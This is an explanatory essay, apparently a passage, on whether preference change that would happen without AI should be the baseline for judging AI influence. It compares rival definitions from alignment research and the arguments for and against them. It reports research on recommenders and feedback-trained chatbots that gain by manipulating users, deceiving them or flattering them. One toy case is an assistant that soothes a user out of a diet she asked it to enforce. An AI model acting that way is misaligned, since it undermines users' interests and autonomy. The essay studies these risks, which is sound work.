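# Whether Preference Change That Would Happen Without AI Deserves Priority

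## Preference change with and without an AI system

Preference change is a change over time in what a person wants, likes or ranks above something else. Age, habit, friends, advertising and television all cause it, and now so does software that recommends, advises or converses. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values) disagree about which changes caused by such software are acceptable. One proposal judges them against the change the same person would have undergone without the AI system. Papers often call this change "natural", though "unassisted drift" is more neutral.

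The fictional case of Maya shows how hard it can be to tell which preference changes an AI system caused. In January she reads mostly local news, cooks at home and eats meat most days. She then installs an app with a recommender system, software that chooses which articles, videos and recipes she sees. By December she reads mostly national political commentary, has nearly given up meat and orders delivery for dinner twice a week. During the same year, a meal-delivery company advertises to her on buses and on her phone, her closest friend becomes a vegetarian, and she watches a television series about farming and a lot of election coverage. She also occasionally asks a chatbot what to cook.

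### What a preference is, and why it changes

A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher, as shown by her choices, ratings or stated judgments. Economists usually infer preferences from choices. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) object that this gives only a partial picture, since people choose with limited time and knowledge. Asking people directly is also imperfect, because they may not answer honestly and the wording of the question can sway them. These signs of preference can also disagree. Maya might open an angry column every morning, give it two stars, and tell her friend that she wishes she cared less about such things. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and Franklin and colleagues think that any ethics of preference change has to take account of meta-preferences.

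Preferences also differ in depth. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes among immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Ordering takeout on a rainy evening satisfies an immediate want. Giving up meat may reflect a change in identity or values, or it may only be a way to accommodate a vegetarian friend who often comes to dinner.

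A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences, whatever its cause. Some economists have doubted that such shifts matter much. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that assuming different tastes had explained no significant behaviour, and that analysts do better to hold tastes fixed and look at income and circumstances. On that view, Maya always liked quick, cheap food, and delivery became cheaper. Carroll, Foote and colleagues review this debate in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They grant that changing tastes complicate the mathematics but consider the influence of AI systems on people too important to leave out. They also warn against mistaking other changes for preference shifts. Methods that infer preferences from behaviour also pick up hunger, mood and false beliefs, so a person who has skipped lunch may appear to have changed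 tastes.

Still, a good deal of psychology supports the idea that preferences change. In the research that Kanwal and Tran collect, adolescents give more weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, and older people give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships. Hunger and scarcity make people favour immediate relief. Choosing can also change preferences. People often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Franklin and colleagues add that people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and that behaviour and preferences influence each other. Maya cooked her first lentil curry because her friend was coming over, and doing so may have created a liking she did not have before.

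### How a system can change a preference

Some influence is deliberate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which has learned a user's values and emotional weak points could gradually shift her wants in commercially or politically valuable directions by tailoring each argument to her, which broad advertising cannot do. The paper reports no case of a model doing this. The line between advertising and AI advice is also getting harder to draw. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, OpenAI began testing labelled adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. OpenAI says the adverts do not influence the answers, but Maya could now see an advert for the delivery company and the cooking advice on the same screen.

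Influence can also happen by accident. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to cut late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. They attribute this to the campaign exposing a strong, previously hidden demand for the content it promoted, which the recommender then adapted to. The study measured what people did on the platform, so it doesn't establish whether their tastes changed.

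### Why changing the person can pay

An influence incentive exists when a system scores best by changing the user's preferences. Such an incentive can arise without anyone intending it, because training tends to favour whatever behaviour earns a higher score.

A recommender may be scored on engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences produce more engagement than others. There may be more content that suits them, and a strong taste for one kind of thing can produce more engagement than a mild interest in many. In January, Maya has only a passing interest in the council, the weather and a recipe or two, so she produces little engagement. If she followed political commentary every day, it would be easier to find content for her. When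 the score counts her clicks over the whole year, showing her commentary she only half likes for a few weeks can gain many times more clicks later than it loses at first. The score also doesn't penalize changing her tastes, so a recommender could overwrite them completely and still perform well, provided she kept clicking.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy material, but exposure to it makes him enjoy it. The first exposure lowers the system's score by as much as each later one raises it, so over three or more steps the system scores highest by continuing to expose him. Making the system look only one step ahead removes this incentive but can leave others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, because the click counts immediately and the user's loss of trust comes too late to affect the score.

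Training chatbots on user approval creates a similar pull. Companies have reasons to train on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, because the data cost them nothing and satisfied users come back. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulated experiments that this kind of training could lead to significantly more harmful behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes one way this happens, in which ratings reward affirmation and a model's emotional support turns into endorsement of whatever the user believes. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare.

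The most awkward example is the 2024 paper's opening case, in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than holding her to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Because her contentment is real, measuring it cannot reveal what happened to her.

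These are toy cases and simulations, and an incentive is weaker evidence than an observed effect. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### Relative to what?

The difference between Maya's preferences in January and in December is a preference shift, but it does not measure the app's effect. Suppose that political commentary made up a tenth of her reading in January and six tenths in December, and that reading is a fair sign of taste. Suppose too that, without the app, election coverage and conversations with friends would have raised the share to four tenths. Then the share rose by five tenths, of which unassisted drift accounts for three and the app for two.

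Anyone who claims that a system influenced a person is comparing what happened with some other course of events, called the baseline, even if they don't say so. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask "relative to what?" and use as their baseline how the person would have changed without the system.

A baseline can also reveal influence when a person's preferences stay the same. Suppose Maya's friend would have talked her out of eating meat, but the app served her so many steak recipes that she never gave it up. Her tastes in December would match her tastes in January, even though the app had a large effect. Researchers call this lock-in, which means that a person is held to earlier preferences she would otherwise have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related worry that assistants fitted closely to a user's past preferences become steadily more outdated as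 culture and circumstances change.

The choice of comparison can change the answer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative opinions. Nature Asia reports that switching the other way had little effect on users' views or on which accounts they followed. Somebody who ran only the second comparison might conclude that the algorithm has no effect. Earlier experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found that switching off the algorithm barely altered political attitudes, but according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, they could not determine whether early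 exposure had already shaped people's views. Similarly, deleting the app in December would show how Maya changes when she stops after a year of use, not how she would have changed had she never installed it.

The comparison "without the app" needs to be specified, because Maya would have spent those hours on something else. She might have read a newspaper, used a rival app or watched more television. Researchers who study social media have compared a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all, and they disagree about which comparison is fairest. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so for an educational system the right comparison may be a human tutor. The formal definitions of unassisted drift also differ in the baseline they use.

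### How much, and whether it was acceptable

Writing on AI influence tends to conflate two questions that arise about Maya's year: how much the app changed her preferences, and whether it was acceptable for the app to do so. The size of a change does not determine whether it is acceptable. A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, describes a person who doubts an exotic recipe from a cooking AI and ends up loving the dish. That may be a big change, but hardly anyone would object to it. If the app hid bad reviews of one brand of sausage from Maya and she came to like the brand slightly more, she would have good reason to complain, even though the change was tiny.

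Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation. They treat how a preference formed as part of what makes a change permissible. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise holds that only some changes are legitimate and should guide an AI system, and that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind a change. Comparing preferences with a baseline shows the size and direction of a change but not its mechanism.

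A baseline can therefore be used to measure how much influence there was, or to justify some changes as acceptable, usually on the ground that whatever would have happened anyway is all right. Measuring from a baseline doesn't require endorsing it, just as surveyors measure altitude from sea level without treating sea level as the best height to live at.

Researchers can easily slip from using a baseline to measure influence to using it to justify judgments about influence. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition only measures, since it counts any departure from the baseline as influence, whether good or bad. The 2022 paper goes further by treating shifts close to the natural ones as "safe", flagging the rest for investigation and proposing to penalise them in training. The reason is caution, because when designers do not know which shifts are good, staying near a trusted set should prevent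 very bad outcomes. The researchers concede that such a set will be incomplete, so the method will also penalise recommenders that do no harm. Kanwal and Tran also make the measurement part of a rule, by proposing a limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone from the baseline.

### The dispute

People who want to give unassisted drift priority point out that a system that talks to Maya every day will change her somehow, and somebody has to decide which changes to allow. If the app's designers decide, a company is choosing what its customers should want, and it has a financial interest in the choice. Good intentions only partly help, because a designer who is sure that Maya would be better off with less meat and calmer news is still steering her by the designer's own judgment. A reference point outside the designer's opinions limits that power, and the course Maya's tastes would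 have taken without the system seems an obvious candidate.

Critics answer that others would still influence Maya without the app. The delivery company paid to shape her appetite and broadcasters chose which parts of the election she saw, so calling the result natural hides their influence. Kanwal and Tran, who use a baseline themselves, accept that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but fails when a person's existing course already involves structural harm, such as addiction or discrimination. They argue that protecting the person's agency may then require intervention. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that evaluating a system by the preferences people would have in the natural course means giving up on helping anyone improve beyond it.

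The disagreement is sharpest where an AI system counteracts another influence. Suppose the adverts persuade Maya that the company's meals are healthy, but she stops liking them when the chatbot correctly tells her how much salt they contain. Under a rule that gives priority to the preferences she would have had without the chatbot, the chatbot's correction is objectionable but the adverts' influence is not. Defenders of the rule can accept this result, arguing that a company allowed to correct Maya's view of a ready meal would soon claim the right to correct her view of an election.

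## Rival definitions of unassisted change

Researchers have defined unassisted change in at least five ways: as the preferences a person starts with, the path her preferences would follow if the system did nothing, the path under some default that the designers trust, the path of an ideally informed person who controls her own development, or the path if the system showed her random items. Judging the same system against two of these baselines can lead to opposite conclusions.

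### The preferences a person starts with

The simplest baseline is Maya's tastes in January, so any later change counts as a departure. Carroll and colleagues used this baseline in their 2022 paper, alongside one based on random items, and called it "very crude". A system that held Maya to it would lock in her January tastes.

A baseline is only useful with some way to measure distance from it. Carroll and colleagues describe a person's preferences and an item of content as two lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the person's engagement with the item, which is high when the item suits her. They take the items Maya picked under the system and score each one twice, once with her actual preferences and once with the preferences she would have had on the baseline path. The distance is the sum of the differences:

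D = Σ E[ x·u − x·v ]

Here x is the item she picked at a given step, u is her actual preferences at that step, and v is her preferences on the baseline path. E averages over chance, and Σ sums over the steps. If an angry column is worth 0.9 to Maya now and would have been worth 0.4 to her on the baseline path, it adds 0.5 to the distance.

This measure misses any change unrelated to the items Maya picks. If the app wiped out her interest in gardening and she never picked a gardening article, the distance would stay the same. A difference is negative when she would have enjoyed an item more on the baseline path, so one item can cancel out another. The researchers say other measures could easily replace theirs.

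### The path if the system did nothing

A baseline that fixes Maya's preferences at their starting point excludes the change she would have undergone without AI. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues account for this change with a baseline they call natural reward evolution.

At each step of their model, the AI system takes an action and the person is in a cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers everything that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores events. The system's action can affect both the world and the person's next cognitive state.

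A policy, written π (pi), is the system's rule for choosing actions. The inaction policy, π_noop, always chooses "no operation", which means doing nothing. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for the whole sequence of the person's cognitive states, from θ₀ at the start to the last step the model covers. P(ξ | π) is the probability of each possible sequence when the system follows policy π. With these symbols, the definitions are short:

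- The natural reward evolution is P(ξ | π_noop), the probabilities of the person's possible paths when the system always does nothing.
- A policy π influences the person if P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop), meaning that the probabilities under that policy differ from those under inaction.
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person.

Suppose that without the app Maya would have had a 30% chance of giving up meat during the year. The app influences her if it raises that chance to 50% or lowers it to 10%, so the definition covers lock-in. But the definition gives only a yes or no answer, so a rise to 31% counts as influence just as a rise to 90% does. Finding how much influence there was requires a separate measure, such as the distance above.

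The definition counts a change as influence even if the system gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour happens to change people, that is still influence, and the objective still creates an incentive for it. Because θ includes beliefs, the chatbot's correction about salt also counts as influence if it changes how Maya rates the meal. The researchers would generally rather exclude changes of belief, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate them in practice.

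The harder problem is defining what it means for a system to do nothing. A chatbot can stay silent, although having a chatbot that never answers is not quite the same as having no chatbot. A news feed has to show something. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a recommender can offer a user either ordinary news or clickbait, and neither choice is inaction. Carroll and colleagues treat the news as the "do nothing" action because they expect that a recommender driven by upvotes, such as Reddit's, would show it by default. They admit that this is "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default, offering ordinary news could count as influencing the user. The example also shows that "without the system" can mean "with a simpler system".

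They defend the definition as a tool for theoretical analysis, and say designers should be especially cautious about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it gives the designer of a news feed no baseline.

### A default that the designers trust

One way around the problem is to choose a default instead of relying on inaction. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) define "delicate state" as any part of the world that is hard to write a score for and easy to damage by deliberate influence, which might include a person's political beliefs. They want to train systems that have no incentive to use delicate state as a means to an end, so during training they score the system as though the person's preferences had followed a "natural" course that the system's actions cannot affect.

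They suggest three ways to estimate that course. They consider it most principled to pick a default policy that the designers trust and simulate how the person would change under it. Designers who cannot simulate the whole system can assume a rule for how preferences evolve. If they expect little change, they can freeze the preferences, which is the same as using the starting-preferences baseline.

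This definition depends mostly on what the designer trusts. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, using a policy that picked articles at random as the trusted default. They assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step. Under that rule, natural change means growing more attached to what one already likes. They offer the rule as a rough approximation, and a designer who believes that people tire of their favourites could just as easily write the opposite rule. The same system would then face a different standard, even though nothing about the users had changed.

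Farquhar and colleagues also use their baseline for a different purpose than Carroll and colleagues do. They want to remove the system's reason for pushing people away from the natural course, not to keep people close to it. A system trained this way may still change people as a side effect. They accept this only where the delicate state is "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. Under the 2024 definition, those side effects also count as influence.

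### An ideal reader and a random feed

The most ambitious definition comes from Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper. They explain what it could mean for preferences to change "naturally" by imagining a user who is "omniscient" and has full agency over how her preferences evolve. She can directly access and process all content, and no recommender limits her to a slate, the short list of items that such systems offer.

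Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who sees random slates. Their reason is that a random recommender at least has no policy of its own steering the user. An ordinary recommender also shapes what people believe is available. If Maya's feed is full of political quarrels, she may conclude that there is little else to read. The researchers call the path a user would follow under random slates "natural preference shifts" and use this version in their experiments.

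Elsewhere in the paper they describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender at all, which is a different idea. Without a recommender, Maya would read what her newspaper prints and watch what broadcasters schedule, while the ideal reader would survey everything and choose. There is no reason to expect the two to end up with the same tastes, so a random feed cannot reliably stand in for both.

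Random slates are an especially weak stand-in for the ideal reader. They remove the recommender's bias, but Maya still sees only a handful of items, lacks the time to absorb more, and has no say in what comes next.

The random feed has other weaknesses. It mirrors the pool of available content, which was spread evenly over all types of content in the 2022 simulation but is lopsided in practice. If six in ten available articles are sensational, about six in ten articles in a random feed will be too, and publishers may have written them because earlier recommenders rewarded sensationalism.

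The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing. A real Maya, shown a feed of random articles, might well close the app, in which case the random baseline describes her as reading on when she would have stopped.

Carroll and colleagues represent a preference as a direction on a circle, and their simulated users started at around 130 degrees. Under random slates, most users moved towards 80 degrees, while a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them to near 270, on the other side of the circle. Both shifts follow from how the researchers built the users. They made users choose more consistently around 80 degrees, and even more consistently around 270, so those preferences produced more engagement. They also made users lean towards preferences they expected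 to benefit from. The natural shift in this simulation is therefore a milder case of people adjusting to what is convenient, and nothing makes 80 degrees a better place to end up than 130.

### How random content changes people

The drift also occurs outside that simulation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three well-known psychological effects into formulas for how recommendations change tastes.

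In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like what they see often. The formula moves a person's preference a fixed fraction of the way towards each item she sees:

new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

The fraction γ (gamma) is 0.1 in most of the simulations. Repeating the step with random items pulls a person's preference, on average, towards the middle of the pool. After ten items, about 35% of her original preference remains (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and the average of the pool supplies the rest. The simulated items were scattered around zero, so people on a random feed lost their strong tastes and ended up clustered around zero. On this model, Maya's "natural" path under random items is for her tastes to move towards the average of whatever the catalogue contains.

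Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with various proportions. Each exposure to a shape raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the picture drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to do more of what has been rewarding and less of what has been unpleasant. In the model, an item that is better than a person's recent average moves her towards that kind of content, and a disappointing one moves her away. A random feed contains plenty of both, so Maya will learn likes and dislikes that depend on which items she happens to see.

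Hedonic adaptation is the return of feelings to a usual level after a change. In one study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. In the model, this return happens whatever the person sees, so it is part of unassisted drift under any baseline that allows change. A random feed distorts drift through exposure and conditioning, which depend on the content, but not through adaptation.

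Farquhar and colleagues found the same thing in their simulated recommender, where preferences drifted even when recommendations were wholly random. This mostly follows from their assumption that users become more interested in whatever they see. The psychological experiments are better evidence that the assumption is roughly right, though most of them lasted seconds or days, and Curmei and colleagues have not tested their formulas on data from a working recommender. They also criticize the 2022 paper for taking its model of changing users from economics without discussing whether it suits recommenders. How much a year of random articles would change a real reader's preferences is unknown, though no change at all would be surprising.

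### What "without the AI" removes

Even when the baseline is settled, it must be clear which AI is being removed. If only Maya's news app disappears, she may install a rival that works in much the same way. If the rival would have led her to the same tastes, the comparison would show that her app had no influence, and the rival's makers could say the same about theirs. Removing every recommender system avoids this problem, but the baseline then depends on what she would do instead, such as watching television. Removing all AI is even harder to imagine, because it would also change the people and media around her. Her friend may find recipes through a recommender, and the newspaper may use software to choose its headlines.

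The 2024 definition is the narrowest. Under its inaction policy, one system does nothing while the others keep running, so anything a rival chatbot persuades Maya of counts as part of her natural path. This suits a company that wants to know what its own product does. It works poorly for a regulator concerned about recommenders in general, because each of several similar products could look harmless when compared with a world that contains the rest.

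The starting date of the comparison also matters. A forecast of how a current user's preferences would develop under a new recommender can miss changes that earlier recommenders have already caused. Carroll and colleagues (2022) therefore also ask how her preferences would have developed if the new recommender had been there from her first visit.

To answer that, they estimate her initial preferences from her later choices and then simulate the alternative history. In their tests, these estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than their forecasts, probably in part because the method only approximates her initial preferences. This would be harder with real users. Someone of thirty who has used recommenders since she was thirteen has no adult preferences from before them, so estimating a baseline that starts before her first recommender means starting with a child's tastes and guessing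 how they would have developed.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, by contrast, restarts the forecast from the person's current state at each new decision, so the system's past effects on her become part of the starting point. If an app shifted Maya's preferences a little each month, each month's comparison would show only that month's shift.

### One reader and three baselines

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose Maya's interest in sensational news, scored from 0 to 1, is 0.50 in January. She uses the app all year and reaches 0.62 by December. If the app had shown her random items instead, she would have reached 0.55, because the pool of items is slightly more sensational than her tastes. With no recommender at all, she would have watched a lot of television and reached 0.70.

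| Baseline | Her interest in December on that baseline | Measured influence of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| Random items | 0.55 | +0.07 |
| No recommender, heavy television | 0.70 | −0.08 |

By the first two baselines, the app made Maya more interested in sensational news, and by the third, it made her less interested than she would otherwise have been. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures the total change over the year, whatever caused it. The second measures the effect of the app's selection, compared with an unselective feed drawn from the same pool. Only the third measures the effect of having the app at all, and it depends on the guess about television being right. None of them compares her with the ideally informed reader, whose unknown score could be, for example, 0.30 or 0.80.

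The start date for measuring influence can also change the result. Suppose that switching to random items in June, after six months with the app, would have left her at 0.59 in December. The app's influence is then +0.03 measured from June, compared with +0.07 measured from January.

The choice of baseline matters once designers penalise distance from it. With the random baseline, the app would score better by lowering Maya's interest in sensational news from 0.62 towards 0.55. With the television baseline, it would score better by raising her interest to 0.70.

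## Arguments for giving unassisted change priority

Many people feel that a change Maya would have undergone anyway needs less defence than one that software produced, though few would want an app to raise her interest in sensational news just because television would have raised it. Giving priority to unassisted drift turns this feeling into a rule that the drift is acceptable unless someone shows otherwise, and that any departure from it needs a justification. Five arguments support some version of this rule, but some of them support only using the drift as the baseline for measuring influence, not treating it as acceptable.

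### Developers answer for what they change

1. A developer is responsible only for the difference its system makes to a person.
2. That difference is the gap between how she turns out with the system and how she would have turned out without it.
3. The change she would have undergone anyway lies outside the gap.
4. So the developer has to justify the gap but not the drift.

In the case of Maya's political reading, the app's makers are responsible for the two tenths that the app added, but not for the election coverage. They cannot claim to have had no part in the change because, as Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out, anyone who chooses which recommender to release is also choosing how to influence its users.

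The argument has a problem when several causes are each enough to produce the same change, which philosophers call overdetermination. If a rival app would have changed Maya's reading just as much, each company can truthfully claim that its app made no difference, so neither is responsible for the two tenths. The argument therefore makes each developer responsible for less as products become more alike.

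Defenders can reply by dropping the word "only". Two arsonists who set fire to opposite ends of the same house are both guilty, even though either fire would have destroyed it. Similarly, a regulator could compare Maya's reading with a world that has neither app, then divide responsibility for the two tenths between the companies. The reply works, although somebody has to decide which products to group together in the comparison.

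Even in this form, the argument supports using unassisted change only to measure a system's influence. A change isn't good just because the developer didn't cause it, and the developer's own influence may be beneficial. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that beneficial influence can be the main reason for building a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

### Nobody knows which changes are good

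1. Designers do not know which preference changes are good for people.
2. The changes people undergo without the system are familiar and mostly tolerable.
3. A system that moves people far from those changes could do damage that nobody foresaw.
4. So designers should keep people near their unassisted path until they know more.

Carroll and colleagues base the "safe" shifts in their 2022 paper on this reasoning. In their summary, "we don't know what good shifts are", but "things shouldn't go too bad" near trusted shifts.

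The idea comes from AI safety research on side effects. If a robot is scored only on how fast it fetches coffee, it has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way. Likewise, leaving preference change out of a recommender's score amounts to setting the penalty for it at zero. The researchers argue that zero is wrong, even if nobody knows the right penalty, and they describe their substitute as a way of hedging their bets.

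There is good support for the claim that designers don't know which preferences are desirable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that some human traits may have no proper ethical ranking, or that it may be wrong to write one down. Where a ranking does exist, people may not trust the designers to describe it. Even in their own simple simulation, Farquhar and colleagues could not say which final preferences would be desirable. Carroll and colleagues observe that in the toy example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, changing the story but none of the numbers can make the system's influence look welcome. Few people would object if Bob had come to enjoy chamber music after disliking it at first, even though the mathematics would be the same.

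But if designers can't tell good changes from bad ones, they can't know that unassisted changes are tolerable either. Some of the most familiar unassisted changes are sliding into alcoholism, taking up gambling and hardening in a prejudice. Designers can also judge some changes better than others. *Position*, which argues that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws, separates questions with an outside benchmark, such as accuracy and lawfulness, from questions without one, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation. It recommends that AI adapt to people's differing values on the second kind. If the app makes Maya more likely to believe a false health claim, designers can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing what she would have believed otherwise.

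The best reply is that designers need to know only how bad things can get, which is easier than knowing what is good. People have long experience of the harms that come with ordinary life. They can recognise a friend who is drinking too much, and there are doctors and laws to help. A system used by millions could change all of their preferences in an unfamiliar way at the same time, before anybody had learned to recognise the damage. This is a reason to prefer unassisted change even if its average result is mediocre. But the reply covers only paths that people have experience with, such as spending evenings watching television. Almost nobody has spent a year reading random articles, so the 2022 paper's rationale gives little support to the random feed it uses to stand in for natural change.

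Caution doesn't have to mean staying near the drift, either. The 2024 paper proposes a different cautious rule, called unambiguous desirability:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when a person in cognitive state θ does all the scoring, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The rule permits a system to change someone as long as every version of her that could result, including the present one, would rate its conduct at least as highly as inaction. A tutor might pass if the pupil is glad of the lessons both before and after. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the version of Bob who dislikes conspiracy material would object to any exposure to it. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many domains only inaction will qualify.

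The argument from ignorance supports the justifying use only as a provisional default, and mainly for questions without an outside benchmark. Under this default, an unfamiliar change is a reason to investigate, but not yet a reason to condemn the system. Considering whether a change in the opposite direction would look just as bad (the reversal test) can help check whether this caution is more than status-quo bias.

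### Many influences against one optimiser

1. Without the system, many people and organisations pull a person's preferences in different directions.
2. Their pulls partly cancel out, and each one exposes her to views against which she can check the others.
3. A single system that optimises a score can push steadily in whichever direction raises it.
4. So a person is safer with the unassisted mix.

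A lack of coordination could matter because independent influences tend to partly cancel out. Suppose a hundred influences each push Maya one unit left or right on some scale. If they all push the same way, she moves a hundred units. If a coin toss decides each direction, she typically ends up about ten units from where she began, because the net effect of independent pushes tends to grow with the square root of their number.

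Farquhar and colleagues make this idea more precise by calling a state stable if accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. They also draw on the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type out a whole command before deleting their files protects them from accidents but does nothing to stop a thief.

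Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be like the puzzle box, in that deliberate attempts to change them might do harm but stray influences usually won't. Most people can think critically and independently, and others pull them in many directions. If so, an AI system with no incentive to change political beliefs is fairly safe around them, even though it will have some effect. Farquhar and colleagues don't go further, but someone who wants to give unassisted drift priority can argue that people's exposure to many rival influences makes the drift itself tolerable.

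Neither step is secure. The researchers call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". No number of harmless outcomes can prove a state stable, though one bad outcome can show that it is unstable. In their example of how stability could fail, the articles a reader finds most interesting, given her present outlook, happen to be ones that would radicalise her. A recommender that selects only for her interest then radicalises her as a side effect. The experiment on X, in which moving to the algorithmic feed made users more conservative, gives some evidence that this worry is realistic. It covered only one platform, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that political beliefs resist the influence of an ordinary feed.

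The cancelling-out claim is also fragile because the square-root rule holds only if the pushes are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of the hundred influences would raise Maya's typical movement from about ten units to about thirty-three. How far advertisers and media actually push in the same direction is an empirical question.

Defenders can drop the claim that the pulls cancel and keep the claim about rival voices. Even if nearly everyone around Maya pushes her the same way, she may still meet someone who disagrees and hear why. A system that selects everything she reads could hide that person from her. This version of the argument is better, but it is an objection to concentrated control and has little to do with AI as such. A chatbot that Maya consults alongside her friends and two newspapers adds a voice, while a village with one employer and one newspaper has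 too few voices even without computers. The argument therefore supports the justifying use only where the unassisted influences include rival voices, and it gives no particular reason to measure from a world without AI.

### Change that grows from a person's own history

1. A change in preferences is more a person's own when it grows from her own history, meaning her experiences, earlier values and reflection.
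2. Unassisted change grows from that history.
3. Change that an AI system produces comes from outside it.
4. So unassisted change is more her own and has a stronger claim to respect.

Philosophers discuss this idea under the heading of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. They disagree about whether a person's autonomy depends on how she came to have her motives. Harry Frankfurt held that if a person acts wholeheartedly on a desire that fits with the rest of her mind, how she came to have it makes no difference to her responsibility. If that is right, and it also applies to owning a preference, then Maya's new tastes in December are her own no matter what the app did.

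The usual answer is that wholeheartedness can result from manipulation. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes this point about a person's approval of her own desires, and so defines authentic values as those formed without coercion or manipulation. Alice's approval was manipulated in this way, because her assistant soothed her into eating badly and feeling fine about it.

John Christman proposed a more detailed historical test in 1991, whose conditions Mele sets out in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the way it developed when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's *Defending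 Historical Autonomy* (1993) later extended the account from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states.

This test sorts Maya's changes differently from the rule about drift. Suppose she learns that the app recommended farming documentaries because people who watch them stay on it longer. She thinks it over, decides that the films were accurate, and doesn't mind, so her vegetarianism passes. Then she learns that the delivery company put its posters outside her office because people leaving work are hungry and tired, and she feels used. Her taste for delivered dinners fails, although no AI system was involved. So unassisted change doesn't always grow from a person's history in the relevant way, and assisted change sometimes does.

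Alfred Mele also thinks that history matters, but he reaches a narrower conclusion. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become so. Overnight, and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Most people hesitate to blame her, though her new values may fit together perfectly well. Mele argues only that, for a person to be responsible for such acts, recent manipulation must not have suddenly and radically overturned values she had long held and was responsible for. He doesn't conclude that she must also have the right sort of past.

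He writes about responsibility for actions, so using his account to decide which preferences are authentic takes an extra step. His condition also covers only sudden change, so it doesn't settle whether Maya's tastes are her own after an app shifts them over a year. Another of his cases suggests that the size of the change matters. Phil, a generous man, has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few readers would deny him credit for it, despite the tampering.

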